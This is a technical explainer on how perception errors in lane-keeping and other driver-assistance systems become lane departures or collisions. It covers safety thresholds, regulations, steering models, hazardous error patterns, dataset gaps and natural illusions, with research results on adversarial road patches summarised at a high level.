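# Large errors in learned perception that break safety limits, and how adversarial perturbations cause them

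## How a car steers by learned perception, and where its safety limits lie

Learned perception is software, trained on data, that estimates a vehicle's surroundings from sensor readings such as camera images. Many cars on sale today rely on it for lane keeping, the automatic steering that holds a vehicle in its lane (some papers call this automated lane centering). Every estimate has some error. Small, brief errors usually leave the car well inside its lane, but an error that is large enough and lasts long enough can carry it across the line. Identifying which errors are dangerous requires knowing how the system turns an estimate into steering and how much room the car has on either side.

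In most of these cars, a human driver is supposed to be watching. This is Level 2 on the automation scale from the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 to 5. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers such driver assistance, leaves the driver responsible for control at all times. Researchers assume a watching driver when they set safety limits, as the derivation below shows.

### From camera image to steering angle

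In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) divide a typical lane-keeping system into three steps: lane detection, lateral control and vehicle actuation. They tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that runs in ordinary cars.

To detect lanes, software crops each front-camera image to the relevant stretch of road, and a deep neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable weights, set by training on examples) marks points along the left and right lane lines. Lane lines change little from one frame to the next, so many of these networks are recurrent, which means they use information from earlier frames to steady the current output. Software then fits a smooth curve, often a polynomial, to each set of points.

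*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) sorts networks into four designs by how they produce those curves. A segmentation network labels every pixel as lane line or background, which takes a lot of computation. A reverse-engineering study found this design in the Tesla Model S. A row-wise network needs less computation because it picks at most one pixel per image row for each line. A curve-fitting network outputs the coefficients of the curve directly, and is light enough for OpenPilot to run on a device much like a smartphone. An anchor-based network starts from straight candidate lines and predicts how far the real line lies to the side of each.

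Lateral control takes the two curves and computes a steering angle. The path for the car to follow normally runs midway between the lines. If ξ_l and ξ_r stand for the polynomial coefficients of the left and right line, the coefficients of the desired path are

ξ_d = ½(ξ_l + ξ_r).

Because the path is the average of the two lane lines, placing one line 0.4 m too far to the right moves the path 0.2 m to the right, while shifting both lines by 0.4 m moves it the full 0.4 m. A controller then works out how to steer along the path. Some systems use proportional-integral-derivative control, which sets the steering from the car's current offset from the path, the sum of past offsets and the rate at which the offset is changing. Others use model predictive control, which simulates the car's motion a short way ahead and chooses the steering that follows the path best. Both methods assume the lane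 curves are correct, so a smooth, plausible curve in the wrong place makes the car steer off course in a way that also looks smooth and plausible.

The last step is actuation, where the steering can move only a limited amount per control cycle, partly because of the mechanics and partly for stability. In the OpenPilot set-up that Sato and colleagues used, the controller ran 100 times a second and the limit was 0.25° per cycle, or 25° per second. Camera frames arrive less often than control cycles, but even if one bad frame led the controller to command a 90° turn, the steering could change by at most 1.25° before the next frame. The effect of an error therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as how large it is.

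Newer end-to-end models merge the first two steps into one network, which turns camera images into a steering command or a path to follow without producing lane lines as an intermediate step. Sato and Chen described such networks in 2022 as a line of research, while the industry kept to separate modules for accountability and safety. With separate modules, an engineer can compare the detected lane line with the true one and see where the fault arose. An end-to-end model may offer no lane estimate to compare, so the engineer has to judge the path or steering command instead. The engineer can measure where the car actually went in either design.

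### Errors, deviations and what sets them off

Perception error is the difference between what the perception system reports and the true value. If y is the car's true sideways distance from the lane centre, positive to the right, and ŷ is the system's estimate of it, the error is e = ŷ − y. For example, if a car is 0.20 m left of centre and its system reports 0.10 m right of centre, the error is 0.30 m.

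Lateral deviation is the true distance from the lane centre, whatever the system reports. In the same example it is 0.20 m. Sato and Chen score lane detectors by the largest deviation over a stretch of driving,

max |L_t − C_t| for t ≤ T_E,

where L_t is the car's sideways coordinate at time t, C_t is the lane centre at that point of the road and T_E is the length of the stretch. Taking the maximum makes sense for safety, since a car that strays over the line for half a second has left its lane however well it drove the rest of the way. The two quantities can come apart in both directions. A gust of wind may push the car half a metre off centre while the estimate stays exact, and a badly wrong estimate may last so briefly that the car hardly moves.

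A safety threshold is the value of a physical quantity beyond which the vehicle counts as unsafe, such as a lateral deviation of 0.735 m on a highway. The threshold applies to the true value, so setting one for errors in the estimated value requires working out how those errors affect the car.

The effect of a perception error is hard to work out because lane keeping runs in a closed loop, where each steering action changes the next camera image. If the detected lane shifts to the right, for instance, the car steers right, and the following frames show road further to the right. In a recorded video, the next frame is the same whatever the network outputs. A test on recordings therefore measures only the perception output, at component level, while a test with the steering connected measures the whole vehicle, at system level.

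Engineers design a lane-keeping system for certain roads, weather and light, which together make up its operational design domain. A typical domain would be a motorway with clear markings in daylight. The domain often excludes roads without lane markings. The European Union, for example, does not require emergency lane-keeping systems to work on such roads, because existing technology finds the lane by detecting the markings. Even within the domain, a circumstance in the scene can activate a weakness of the system and produce a hazardous error. Such a circumstance is called a triggering condition, a term associated with the safety standard ISO 21448. For example, low sun on wet asphalt can make a tar seam shine more brightly than the painted line beside it, causing the network to follow the seam.

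An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input designed to make the model err. It can alter the pixels of an image or a physical object in front of the camera. In Sato and colleagues' dirty road patch attack, it is a pattern of grey stains printed on a patch that looks like an ordinary road repair.

### Where 0.735 m, 0.285 m and 2.5 seconds come from

Sato and colleagues needed a definition of success for that attack, and the one they chose is geometric. A car of width C, centred in a lane of width L, has the same free space on each side, and it touches the line once it has moved sideways by

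(L − C) / 2.

C is the width of a Toyota RAV4 including its mirrors, chosen because the OpenPilot team had used that model to collect the driving data in the experiments. L is the standard lane width from US Federal Highway Administration design guidelines. The results are 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road, consistent with lanes 3.6 m and 2.7 m wide and a car 2.13 m wide.

The highway figure is more than two and a half times the local one. The car is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from lane width. Vehicle width has a comparable effect under the same formula.

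| Vehicle width | Free space per side, 3.6 m lane | Free space per side, 2.7 m lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1.80 m | 0.90 m | 0.45 m |
| 2.13 m | 0.735 m | 0.285 m |
| 2.50 m | 0.55 m | 0.10 m |

An error that leaves a small car within its lane on a local road could put a van over the line. The formula also assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane and stays parallel to it. A car already 0.2 m off centre on a highway has only 0.535 m left on that side, and a car at an angle reaches the line with a front corner first. The limits of 0.735 m and 0.285 m are therefore conventions for one car on two kinds of road. They are reasonable and useful for comparing experiments, but they don't mark the exact point where harm begins. A car may touch an empty shoulder without harm, or hit a parked truck that overhangs the line before reaching the line itself.

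An attentive driver who is ready to take over may be able to correct a slow drift, so the attack has to move the car before the driver can react. Sato and colleagues therefore required the deviation to happen in under 2.5 seconds. They based this limit on a California handbook for commercial drivers, which gives an average of 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to act on it, for a total of 2.5 to 2.75 seconds. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest value to avoid overstating their attack. Covering 0.735 m in 2.5 seconds takes an average sideways speed of only about 0.3 m/s, far slower than walking pace.

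Sato and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this derivation. The handbook figure describes braking, and they apply it to steering by arguing that a driver whose car steers itself holds the wheel as passively as an ordinary driver holds a foot near the brake. Real drivers are probably slower. In a simulator study of Tesla Autopilot that they cite, 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. The short limit is conservative for judging an attack, since it makes success harder to claim, but it is not conservative for designing a safe car. A departure that takes four seconds fails the attack criterion and could still end in a crash, so an engineer who uses 2.5 seconds as a safety margin is assuming that the driver reacts quickly.

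### What the regulations require

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, addresses the same question in terms of lane markings. Its 2018 text requires an active, driver-supervised lane-keeping system (Category B1) to keep the vehicle from crossing a lane marking, within the system's boundary conditions, as long as lateral acceleration stays below a maximum that the manufacturer specifies. For cars travelling between 100 and 130 km/h, that maximum may be anywhere from 0.8 to 3 m/s². At 120 km/h on a flat road, 0.8 m/s² corresponds to a bend with a radius of about 1,400 m, so a system with that limit may cross the marking on a tighter bend without breaking the rule. When a front tyre begins to cross the marking in such a case, the system must keep assisting and must warn the driver with a light and with a sound or a vibration.

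The same text is relevant to the 2.5 seconds because it allows up to 15 seconds with no hands on the wheel before the first visual warning, and up to 30 before an audible one. A driver may therefore be following the rules but not be ready to grab the wheel immediately.

Regulators have amended No. 79 several times since. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, an unofficial record of changes to UN vehicle rules, lists a March 2022 supplement that aligned the lane-centring provisions with the principles of Regulation No. 157. The current wording may therefore differ in detail from the 2018 version. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), another series of amendments, adopted in March 2026, extends the regulation to automated vehicles, including ones without manual controls.

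The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h for extended periods without further driver input. Under its stricter rule, the active system must keep the vehicle inside its lane and must not cross any marking unintentionally, with no exemption for bends above a declared lateral acceleration. The system may still cross a marking deliberately in a few cases, such as lane changes, emergency evasion and making way for an ambulance. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists later amendments up to June 2025 and describes none that changes the basic rule.

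Regulation No. 157 measures a crossing from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking. The research convention measures from the mirrors, which stick out further than the tyres. In the same lane, a car therefore reaches the research threshold first, and it can exceed 0.735 m of lateral deviation while still complying with the regulation. The 2.5-second limit does not apply here because this kind of system cannot rely on a driver who is already watching the road.

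Neither lane-keeping rule sets a limit in metres on lateral deviation or a maximum error for the lane estimate. Both constrain the vehicle and leave the manufacturer to work out how accurate perception must be. Regulation No. 79 does set one sideways distance, for emergency steering to avoid a collision. On a side with no lane marking, the manoeuvre may shift the vehicle by at most 0.75 m. The similarity to 0.735 m looks like coincidence, since the 0.75 m limit applies to the change in the vehicle's position and does not depend on lane width.

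### The same quantities outside lane keeping

Errors in the perceived distance to the vehicle ahead can break a safety limit in much the same way. Up to 60 km/h, Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum following distance equal to the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. At 60 km/h (16.67 m/s), the gap for a passenger car is 1.6 seconds, which gives 26.7 m. If perception overestimates the distance by 5 m and the controller holds the reported distance at 26.7 m, the true distance is only 21.7 m, or 1.3 seconds. The car is then below the minimum, although the reported distance still meets it. An underestimate of 5 m would only make the car follow from farther back, whereas an error to either side in a lane moves the car towards a line.

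Aircraft on the ground offer a closer parallel. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, study an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the distance from the centreline out of camera images, and the aircraft steers to bring that distance to zero. The safety requirement is to stay within 5 m of the centreline. Sharifi and colleagues express it as a single number,

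f(t) = |actual distance at time t| − 5 m,

which is negative while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the threshold. An aircraft 3 m off the line scores −2 m, even if its network reports that it is perfectly centred. The actual distance comes from satellite positioning, and the network's estimate does not enter the formula.

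## How an error in the estimate becomes a departure from the lane

A perception error reaches the road only after passing through a controller, the steering and the car's own motion, and each of these can shrink it, delay it or let it build up. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, write the whole chain as one equation, which gives the car's next state from its present one:

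x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), c)))).

The innermost function, s, is the camera. It turns the car's state x (its position and heading) and the conditions c (lighting, road surface, type of lane marking) into an image. The perception software h turns the image into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a steering angle, and f gives the car's motion over one time step, starting from x. Because the image depends on x, any steering that changes x also changes the next image, which closes the loop.

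An engineer can write down f and g, since one is mechanics and the other is ordinary control software. The camera and the network are harder to write down because light, damp and worn paint affect the image in ways that nobody can fully list. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat s and h as partly unknown and replace them with an approximation to prove a vehicle safe. A cruder approximation, the true value plus an error, is enough to show how errors spread.

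### A constant error in a simple steering model

For f, Hsieh and colleagues use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one and leaves out tyre slip. On a straight road, with every quantity positive to the right, the model is

y(t+1) = y(t) + v sin(θ + δ) Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v/b) sin(δ) Δt.

Here y is the distance from the lane centre to the middle of the front axle, θ is the car's heading relative to the lane, δ is the angle of the front wheels, v is the speed, b is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and Δt is the length of a time step.

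For g they use the Stanley controller, a standard method of steering along a path. With the same signs, and with hats marking estimates, it sets

δ = −θ̂ − arctan(Kŷ/v).

The first term straightens the car and the second points the wheels back towards the centre. The constant K, called the gain, sets how strongly the controller responds to an offset. Hsieh and colleagues simulated an electric cart moving at 2.8 m/s in a 4 m lane, with K = 0.45 per second and a maximum steering angle of 0.61 radians (35°).

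Suppose the heading estimate is exact but the estimated offset is always wrong by e, so that ŷ = y + e. The heading terms cancel, and for small angles the equations reduce to

dy/dt = −K(y + e).

A car that starts in the centre then follows

y(t) = −e(1 − exp(−Kt)).

The minus sign means that the car moves away from the side of the error. If the system reports the car too far to the right, the controller steers left. The car settles e metres off centre, at the point where the system reports an offset of zero and the controller stops correcting. It crosses a safety threshold D only if the error is larger than D, and the crossing takes

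t = (1/K) ln(|e| / (|e| − D)).

With K = 1 per second, and the thresholds of 0.735 m and 0.285 m that Sato and colleagues use for highways and local roads, the formula gives these times:

| Constant error in the estimated offset | Time to reach 0.735 m (highway) | Time to reach 0.285 m (local road) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | never | 3.0 s |
| 0.5 m | never | 0.84 s |
| 0.7 m | never | 0.52 s |
| 0.8 m | 2.5 s | 0.44 s |
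| 1.0 m | 1.3 s | 0.34 s |
| 1.5 m | 0.67 s | 0.21 s |

On the highway, an error of 0.7 m can last indefinitely without carrying the car over the line, but an error of 0.8 m carries it over in about 2.5 seconds, the time Sato and colleagues allow for a driver to react. On the local road, even an error of 0.3 m eventually carries the car over the line.

The table is an illustration. It uses a round value, K = 1, and assumes a straight road and front wheels that can turn to any angle instantly, which real wheels cannot do. The small-angle approximation adds little error by comparison. At 20 m/s, it overstates the initial sideways speed by only about 0.3%, even for the 1.5 m error.

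Heading errors are more dangerous than they look. If the offset estimate is exact but the heading estimate is wrong by a constant angle ε, the car comes to rest at a distance of

(v/K) tan ε

from the centre. At 20 m/s with K = 1, an error of 2.1° is enough to bring the car to the highway threshold, and anything larger takes it across. An error of 4° does so in about 0.75 seconds. For comparison, the slow cart in Hsieh and colleagues' simulation would need a heading error of almost 18° before the middle of its front axle reached the lane line, 2 m from the centre.

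These two results mean that an engineer can't solve the problem by lowering the gain K to make the steering gentler. A lower K slows the car's drift toward a wrong offset, but the car still settles at the same position, and a heading error pushes it further out. At 20 m/s, reducing K from 1 to 0.45 would cut the tolerable heading error from 2.1° to about 0.9°.

### What the steering limit changes

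A car's wheels take time to turn, and the delay matters most for brief errors. A formula from Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, helps to show how much. They study networks that steer directly from camera images, so they start from an error in the steering angle itself. If the front wheels point Δδ away from the correct angle for T seconds, the heading error grows steadily, and the growing heading error moves the car sideways faster and faster. The resulting offset is

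y = v²T²Δδ / (2b).

A steady steering error moves the car sideways by a distance that grows with the square of both the car's speed and the error's duration. Ghalan and colleagues simulated a Tesla Model 3 at 20 mph with 0.668 m of free space on each side. Assuming that an error persists for 1.85 seconds, they calculated that the car can tolerate a steady steering error of about 0.84°. For the same duration at 65 mph, the formula allows only 0.08°. They fitted the 1.85 seconds to the steering bias at which simulated cars began to leave the lane on one road, then kept it for a second road. Their verdicts on the first road stayed the same when they varied the duration within a range whose upper end was 1.7 times its lower end.

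The squared duration of a single camera frame is tiny. Sato and colleagues calculated the effect of one badly wrong frame on OpenPilot at 45 mph. In the 50 milliseconds before the next frame, the steering can turn by at most 1.25°, and the car moves sideways by at most about 0.3 mm. The 0.3 mm figure is consistent with an angle measured at the steering wheel, which in an ordinary car turns roughly 14 times as far as the front wheels. If the front wheels themselves turned 1.25°, the car would move about 4 mm. The steering then needs another 50 milliseconds to turn back, which leaves the car pointing about 0.03° off course. Without any correction, the car would drift roughly a centimetre sideways over the following second.

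If every bad frame added 0.3 mm, a car would need about 2,450 of them, or two minutes of driving, to move 0.735 m sideways. Consecutive errors in the same direction move the car sideways much faster because each one starts from the steering angle left by the previous one. When the wheel turns steadily at its maximum rate, the offset grows with the cube of time. For a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase at 20 m/s, the bicycle model then gives an offset of 0.735 m after about one second, or 20 frames. In Sato and colleagues' simulations of their attack, the car hit a highway barrier after an average of 0.97 seconds at 65 mph, and a truck in the opposite lane of a local road after 1.36 seconds at 45 mph.

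The steering limit therefore rules out the shortest times in the table. For example, a 1.5 m error cannot take the car to the highway threshold in 0.67 seconds if the steering alone needs about a second. Large errors are still unsafe, though. The limit also makes the steering lag behind its commands, which can carry the car past its final position before it settles, so an error slightly below the threshold may be more harmful than the formula suggests.

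### How early errors change later images

So far we have assumed that the error stays the same as the car moves. We have little reason to expect this in a closed loop, because the network receives a different image as soon as the car drifts. Hsieh and colleagues tested LaneNet, a lane-detection network, in simulation and found that its average output did not match the true values. They had to fit the mismatch separately for different combinations of position and heading.

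How the error changes as the car moves can matter more than its initial size. Suppose the system keeps reporting "0.3 m right of centre" however far left the car travels. With K = 1, the controller moves the car left at a constant 0.3 m/s, and the car reaches 0.735 m off centre in 2.45 seconds. By then the error has grown from 0.3 m to more than 1 m. If the error had stayed at 0.3 m, the car would have come to rest 0.3 m off centre, well inside its lane. In the simple model, a modest error is safe only if the estimate still responds to the car's movement.

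Drift can also end an error. If a network has mistaken a tar seam for the lane line, a small change in viewpoint may let it detect the painted line again, and the car then returns to the centre at the same exponential rate as it left. Whether drift ends the error depends on the scene and the network, and a test on recorded images cannot show it.

Sato and colleagues had to account for the car's drift when they designed their road patch, because the camera records the patch from a new position as the car moves. They used a bicycle model to calculate the car's position at each frame, then shifted and rotated a bird's-eye view of the recorded road to match. For comparison, they designed patches for a single frame with random variations in viewpoint. The patches that took the car's motion into account had a success rate more than 50% higher. They suggest that the other patches did worse probably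 because they were partly optimized for views that the drifting car never reaches.

Errors also carry over inside the software. OpenPilot's lane-detection network passes 512 numbers from each frame to the next, its controller starts each calculation from the previous solution, and its steering commands add to the existing angle. An error can outlast the image feature that caused it. Sato and colleagues point out that the steering limit, not this memory, protects against a single bad frame.

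### Hazardous error sequences and patterns

A rule such as "no error above 0.7 m" would miss the stuck estimate, and it would reject many brief errors that barely move the car. Safety analysts need a description that includes time. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) argues that ISO 21448 links weaknesses in a system to hazardous behaviour but has no adequate way to specify which errors are hazardous when their size and timing vary. The paper proposes the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), named after the standard's term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). STEAM adds hazardous error sequences and hazardous error patterns, which describe errors in a component such as perception, and hazardous behaviour patterns, which describe how the whole vehicle then departs from its intended behaviour. It also sorts the conditions in a scenario by whether they affect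 the system's inputs and whether they allow hazardous behaviour to cause harm.

A hazardous error sequence is a series of errors over time that makes the vehicle behave hazardously. A hazardous error pattern describes a whole class of such sequences by the size and timing of their errors. For example, if a detector misses a parked truck for 30 frames in a row and the car fails to brake in time, those misses are a hazardous error sequence. "The detector misses the obstacle in at least 19 of 150 frames" is a pattern, which covers both one long gap and many short ones.

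The 19 frames come from a worked example in which a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. The car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop 5 m short of the vehicle, which takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames of a tenth of a second. While the detector misses the vehicle, the car stops braking and may speed up. When the detector reports the vehicle again, the car brakes as hard as it needs to, up to 8 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima show that no collision can result if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames. Every error has the same size, because the detector either reports the vehicle or doesn't, so the outcome depends on when the errors occur.

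A brief lapse is harmless in this example because the car can make up for it by braking harder later. Two interruptions, of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, use up that spare braking capacity. After the first, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². After the second, even full braking is too weak, and the car hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed as these two, which total 4 seconds.

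That worst moment comes late in the stop. On their figures, the shortest interruption that can cause contact is 1.97 seconds, and it begins when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 m from the obstacle. If the same lapse came at the very start, the car would travel an extra 30 m at full speed and then need to brake at about 1.4 m/s², still far below its maximum. Nineteen missed frames is therefore a cautious limit, because any smaller number is safe whenever the misses occur, and a larger number will not necessarily cause a crash.

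The count also depends on where in the system an engineer counts the misses. Most systems have a tracker, software that follows each object from frame to frame and keeps it in memory through short gaps, so 19 isolated misses might never reach the braking software, though 19 in a row probably would. The calculation assumes exact distance and speed measurements and no reaction delay, so a real car would have less room for error.

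In tighter situations, the tolerable gap in perception is much shorter. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated cars that detect obstacles with lidar and removed the vehicle ahead from the perception output. On a highway, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs, compared with none when no errors were injected. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The cars' emergency braking started only when a collision was 1.2 seconds away, which left little time to make up for the delay.

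Errors too brief to affect steering much can still trigger emergency braking. In the same simulations, a phantom obstacle set off emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of those cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In that time, OpenPilot could have turned the steering wheel by at most 7.5°. Emergency braking is designed to act immediately, so it has much less of the delay that filters out brief errors.

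Such errors can also be scored by the action they force on the car. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scores based on the braking needed to avoid a collision. For a missed object, the score is the hardest evasive braking that the error makes necessary. For a persistent phantom, it is the speed the car loses needlessly. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, such a score would rise from 1 m/s² towards the car's maximum of 8 m/s² as the interruption went on, even though the error stayed the same.

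### A hazardous error pattern for lane keeping

For steering, a hazardous error pattern has to specify size, duration, direction and speed together, since a change in any one of them can turn a harmless error into a departure. The simple steering model gives the trade-off between size and duration. To carry a centred car over a threshold D within T seconds, a constant error in the estimated offset must exceed

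D / (1 − exp(−KT)).

On the highway with K = 1, an error must reach 0.80 m to take the car out of its lane if it lasts 2.5 seconds, 1.16 m if it lasts one second, or 1.87 m if it lasts half a second. These figures ignore the steering limit. When an error is very brief, halving its duration almost doubles the size required. When it lasts a long time, duration hardly matters and the error only has to exceed D.

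The direction of the error can matter more than both. In the same model, a car stays within 0.59 m of the centre if a 1.5 m error switches sides every half second, but crosses the highway threshold if the error stays on one side. The average absolute error is the same in both cases. Ghalan and colleagues first judged their steering networks by the single worst frame, but that test rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two cases in the wrong order. They switched to the average steering error over the lap, in which brief errors of opposite sign cancel out.

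When the error is averaged over a whole lap, a two-second bias in one bend may take the car out of its lane yet barely change the average. Some of Ghalan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the second road, a network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in low sun, although its average steering error in those conditions was 37% of the tolerance. They attribute the failure to larger errors at intermediate strengths of the disturbance. But the simulated car drove with low sun at full strength, so a local error hidden by the average seems at least as plausible. A sound pattern would average over roughly the time the car needs to drift out of its lane.

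The effect of speed depends on which quantity is wrong. A steering error that lasts a given time moves the car sideways by a distance proportional to the square of its speed. A heading error makes the car settle off its intended path by a distance proportional to speed. An error in the estimated offset moves the car sideways at a rate that barely depends on speed, because the Stanley controller steers less sharply for a given offset when the car is going faster.

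When an error is tied to a stretch of road, such as one with worn or misleading markings, driving slower can increase the drift. Suppose 30 m of bad markings cause a constant offset error of 0.8 m. A car at 20 m/s passes them in 1.5 seconds and drifts 0.62 m, staying inside a highway lane. At 10 m/s, with the same gain, it takes 3 seconds and drifts 0.76 m, crossing the line.

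## How gaps in the data lead to large errors

Many large, lasting perception errors begin with a scene that differs from the ones a network learned from. Training sets the network's weights by making its average error on a collection of examples as small as possible. With M images x_i and the correct lane lines y_i for each, training minimises

(1/M) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i),

where f is the network and L is the loss, a number that grows with the error on a single image. The sum depends on the network's output for those M images and no others. A large network can fit them in many ways, and two networks that agree on every training image may place the lane differently in an image that resembles none of them. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, make a related point: two networks with the same performance score can have completely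 different weaknesses, and neither set need be obvious.

The average error on fresh test images estimates the average error on the road if the images are an independent sample of the conditions the car will meet. The estimate no longer holds once the mix of conditions changes. Even when the mix stays the same, the average error can be small despite a serious failure. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a condition that shifts the estimated offset by 1 m. That condition adds only 1 mm to the average error, but in the simple steering model a constant 1 m error takes a car out of a highway lane in about 1.3 seconds.

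### Rare conditions: bends in the road

Curved lanes are rare in some of the most widely used lane datasets. *CurveLane-NAS* (Xu et al., 2020) reports that they appear in about 2% of the images in CULane, 10% in BDD100K and 30% in TuSimple. CULane has about 133,000 images, so fewer than 3,000 of them show curves. A network that always predicted straight lines would be nearly right on almost all the others.

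Curve-fitting lane detectors tend to predict straight lines. *PolyLaneNet* (2020) describes one that has this bias and performs poorly on strongly curved markings. Restricting its output to straight lines lowered its accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points, which shows that getting bends right added little to its accuracy on that data. *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling* (2022) reports a similar difficulty with the CULane dataset. Its network represents lanes as Bézier curves, whose shape depends on a few control points. This eased the problem, and the network scored 62.45 out of 100 on CULane's curved roads.

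The later paper describes TuSimple's mix of curvature as fair enough to learn from, but the earlier one found the bias on that dataset. They may differ partly because they define curves differently, since a gentle bend looks almost straight for the first 20 or 30 m.

On a bend of radius R, a straight line that starts out parallel to the road is off by about d²/(2R) at a distance d ahead. For R = 500 m, that is 0.9 m at 30 m and 2.5 m at 50 m. Both lane lines are off in the same direction, so the midpoint between them shifts by the full amount. The error also stays on the outside throughout the bend, and persistent, one-sided errors like this move a car furthest. A network only partly biased toward straight lines would make a smaller error on the same side.

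One remedy is to collect more images of bends. Xu and colleagues assembled CurveLanes, a set of 150,000 images, more than 90% of which contain curves. But Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for neglected cases may affect performance on others. They also point out that safety engineers measure risk as frequency times severity, whereas standard training gives every image the same weight, even a rare scene where an error could kill someone.

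### Absent conditions and unseen combinations

*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) trained the lane detector CLRNet on one kind of road, weather or time of day and tested it on kinds that were not in its training data. The table gives its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses lines or reports false ones.

| Training condition | F1 in the same condition | F1 in unseen conditions |
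|---|---|---|
| Residential roads | 0.60 | Highway 0.60, suburbs 0.57, urban 0.41, car park 0.37 |
| Clear weather | 0.61 | Fog 0.63, cloud 0.55, overcast 0.54, rain 0.47 |
| Daytime | 0.63 | Night 0.61, dawn or dusk 0.56 |

The detector did much worse in rain and on city streets, but no worse in fog or on highways. So a condition missing from the training data doesn't always cause failure, but engineers have no basis for predicting whether it will. Intuition is unreliable here, since few people would have guessed that fog would be easier than light cloud. The foggy recordings may have come from simpler roads, but the scores group the images by only one property at a time, so they can't show whether that explains the result.

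Some conditions are missing from the data because they did not exist when the engineers collected it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, whose riders a detector would generally have classified as pedestrians. Cameras also age, and a manufacturer may fit a new model of camera, so even a street in the training data can look different in new images.

A dataset may also contain every condition but lack particular combinations of them. For example, it might have many images of rain and many of bends, but none of bends in the rain. Ten properties of a scene with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, so even a very large dataset will lack most of them. The network may handle a new combination correctly, particularly if the two conditions affect different parts of the image. But if rain hides the near markings and a bend makes the far ones essential,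 good results on each condition alone are weak evidence of how the network will perform when both occur together.

### Wrong labels

Mislabelled images cause errors even in conditions that are common in the training data. Suppose annotators regularly trace a tar seam instead of the faded line beside it. The network learns to follow seams, and more images from the same annotators reinforce the error. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the network scores well by repeating it.

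Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous than systematic ones because they don't all bias the network in the same way. Abrecht and colleagues note that small amounts of label noise in training may help a network generalise. They are more concerned about systematic mistakes, and cite work that found labelling errors in both public and private datasets. More data can fill a gap, but it can't correct a consistent labelling error unless someone checks the labels against what was actually on the road.

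### Natural illusions that look like lane lines

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested lane detectors on misleading scenes that occur without any attacker. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, has 14 kinds of natural illusion in 94 scenes built in the driving simulator CARLA. Sunlight passing through a roadside railing, for instance, can cast bright stripes on the asphalt that look like paint. Each kind has five levels of severity.

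The researchers trained seven detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on 50,292 images with and without illusions. The illusions were therefore absent from training by design. On average, accuracy (the share of lane points placed within 20 pixels of the truth) fell by 5.27 percentage points and F1 by 10.49. Averaging the published results for the seven detectors gives these drops for each category:

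| Category | Illusions | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadow reduced accuracy slightly more than any other category, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most disruptive, but reflections reduced F1 more. Severity matters much more than category. Accuracy fell by 2.51 points and F1 by 6.94 at the mildest level, compared with 19.07 and 33.89 at the most severe.

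A detector that loses little accuracy to illusions can still perform worse than one that loses more. SCNN lost the least, 4.05 points, but its accuracy on clean images was only 69.36%. GANet lost the most, 7.53 points, but its accuracy with illusions present was still 80.55%, well above SCNN's on clean images.

All these images are synthetic, so the detectors may have failed because of the rendering rather than the illusions. People rated the images' naturalness at 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for real photographs. A detector trained only on the simulated images had an F1 score of 91.56 on real TuSimple images, not far below the 96.77 of one trained on TuSimple. The TuSimple detector transferred much worse, scoring only 48.34 on LanEvil++. Further training on clean LanEvil++ images raised this to 62.92, so unfamiliar rendering probably explains some of the shortfall, but not all of it.

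The team also tested pairs of illusions, which is relevant to unseen combinations. GANet lost an average of 7.5 points of accuracy with one illusion and 8.9 with two. But shadow and reflection together lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points, less than either did alone in the main test (9.58 for shadow and 10.02 for reflection). Each pair had only 100 images, so the pair test and the main test may differ in difficulty.

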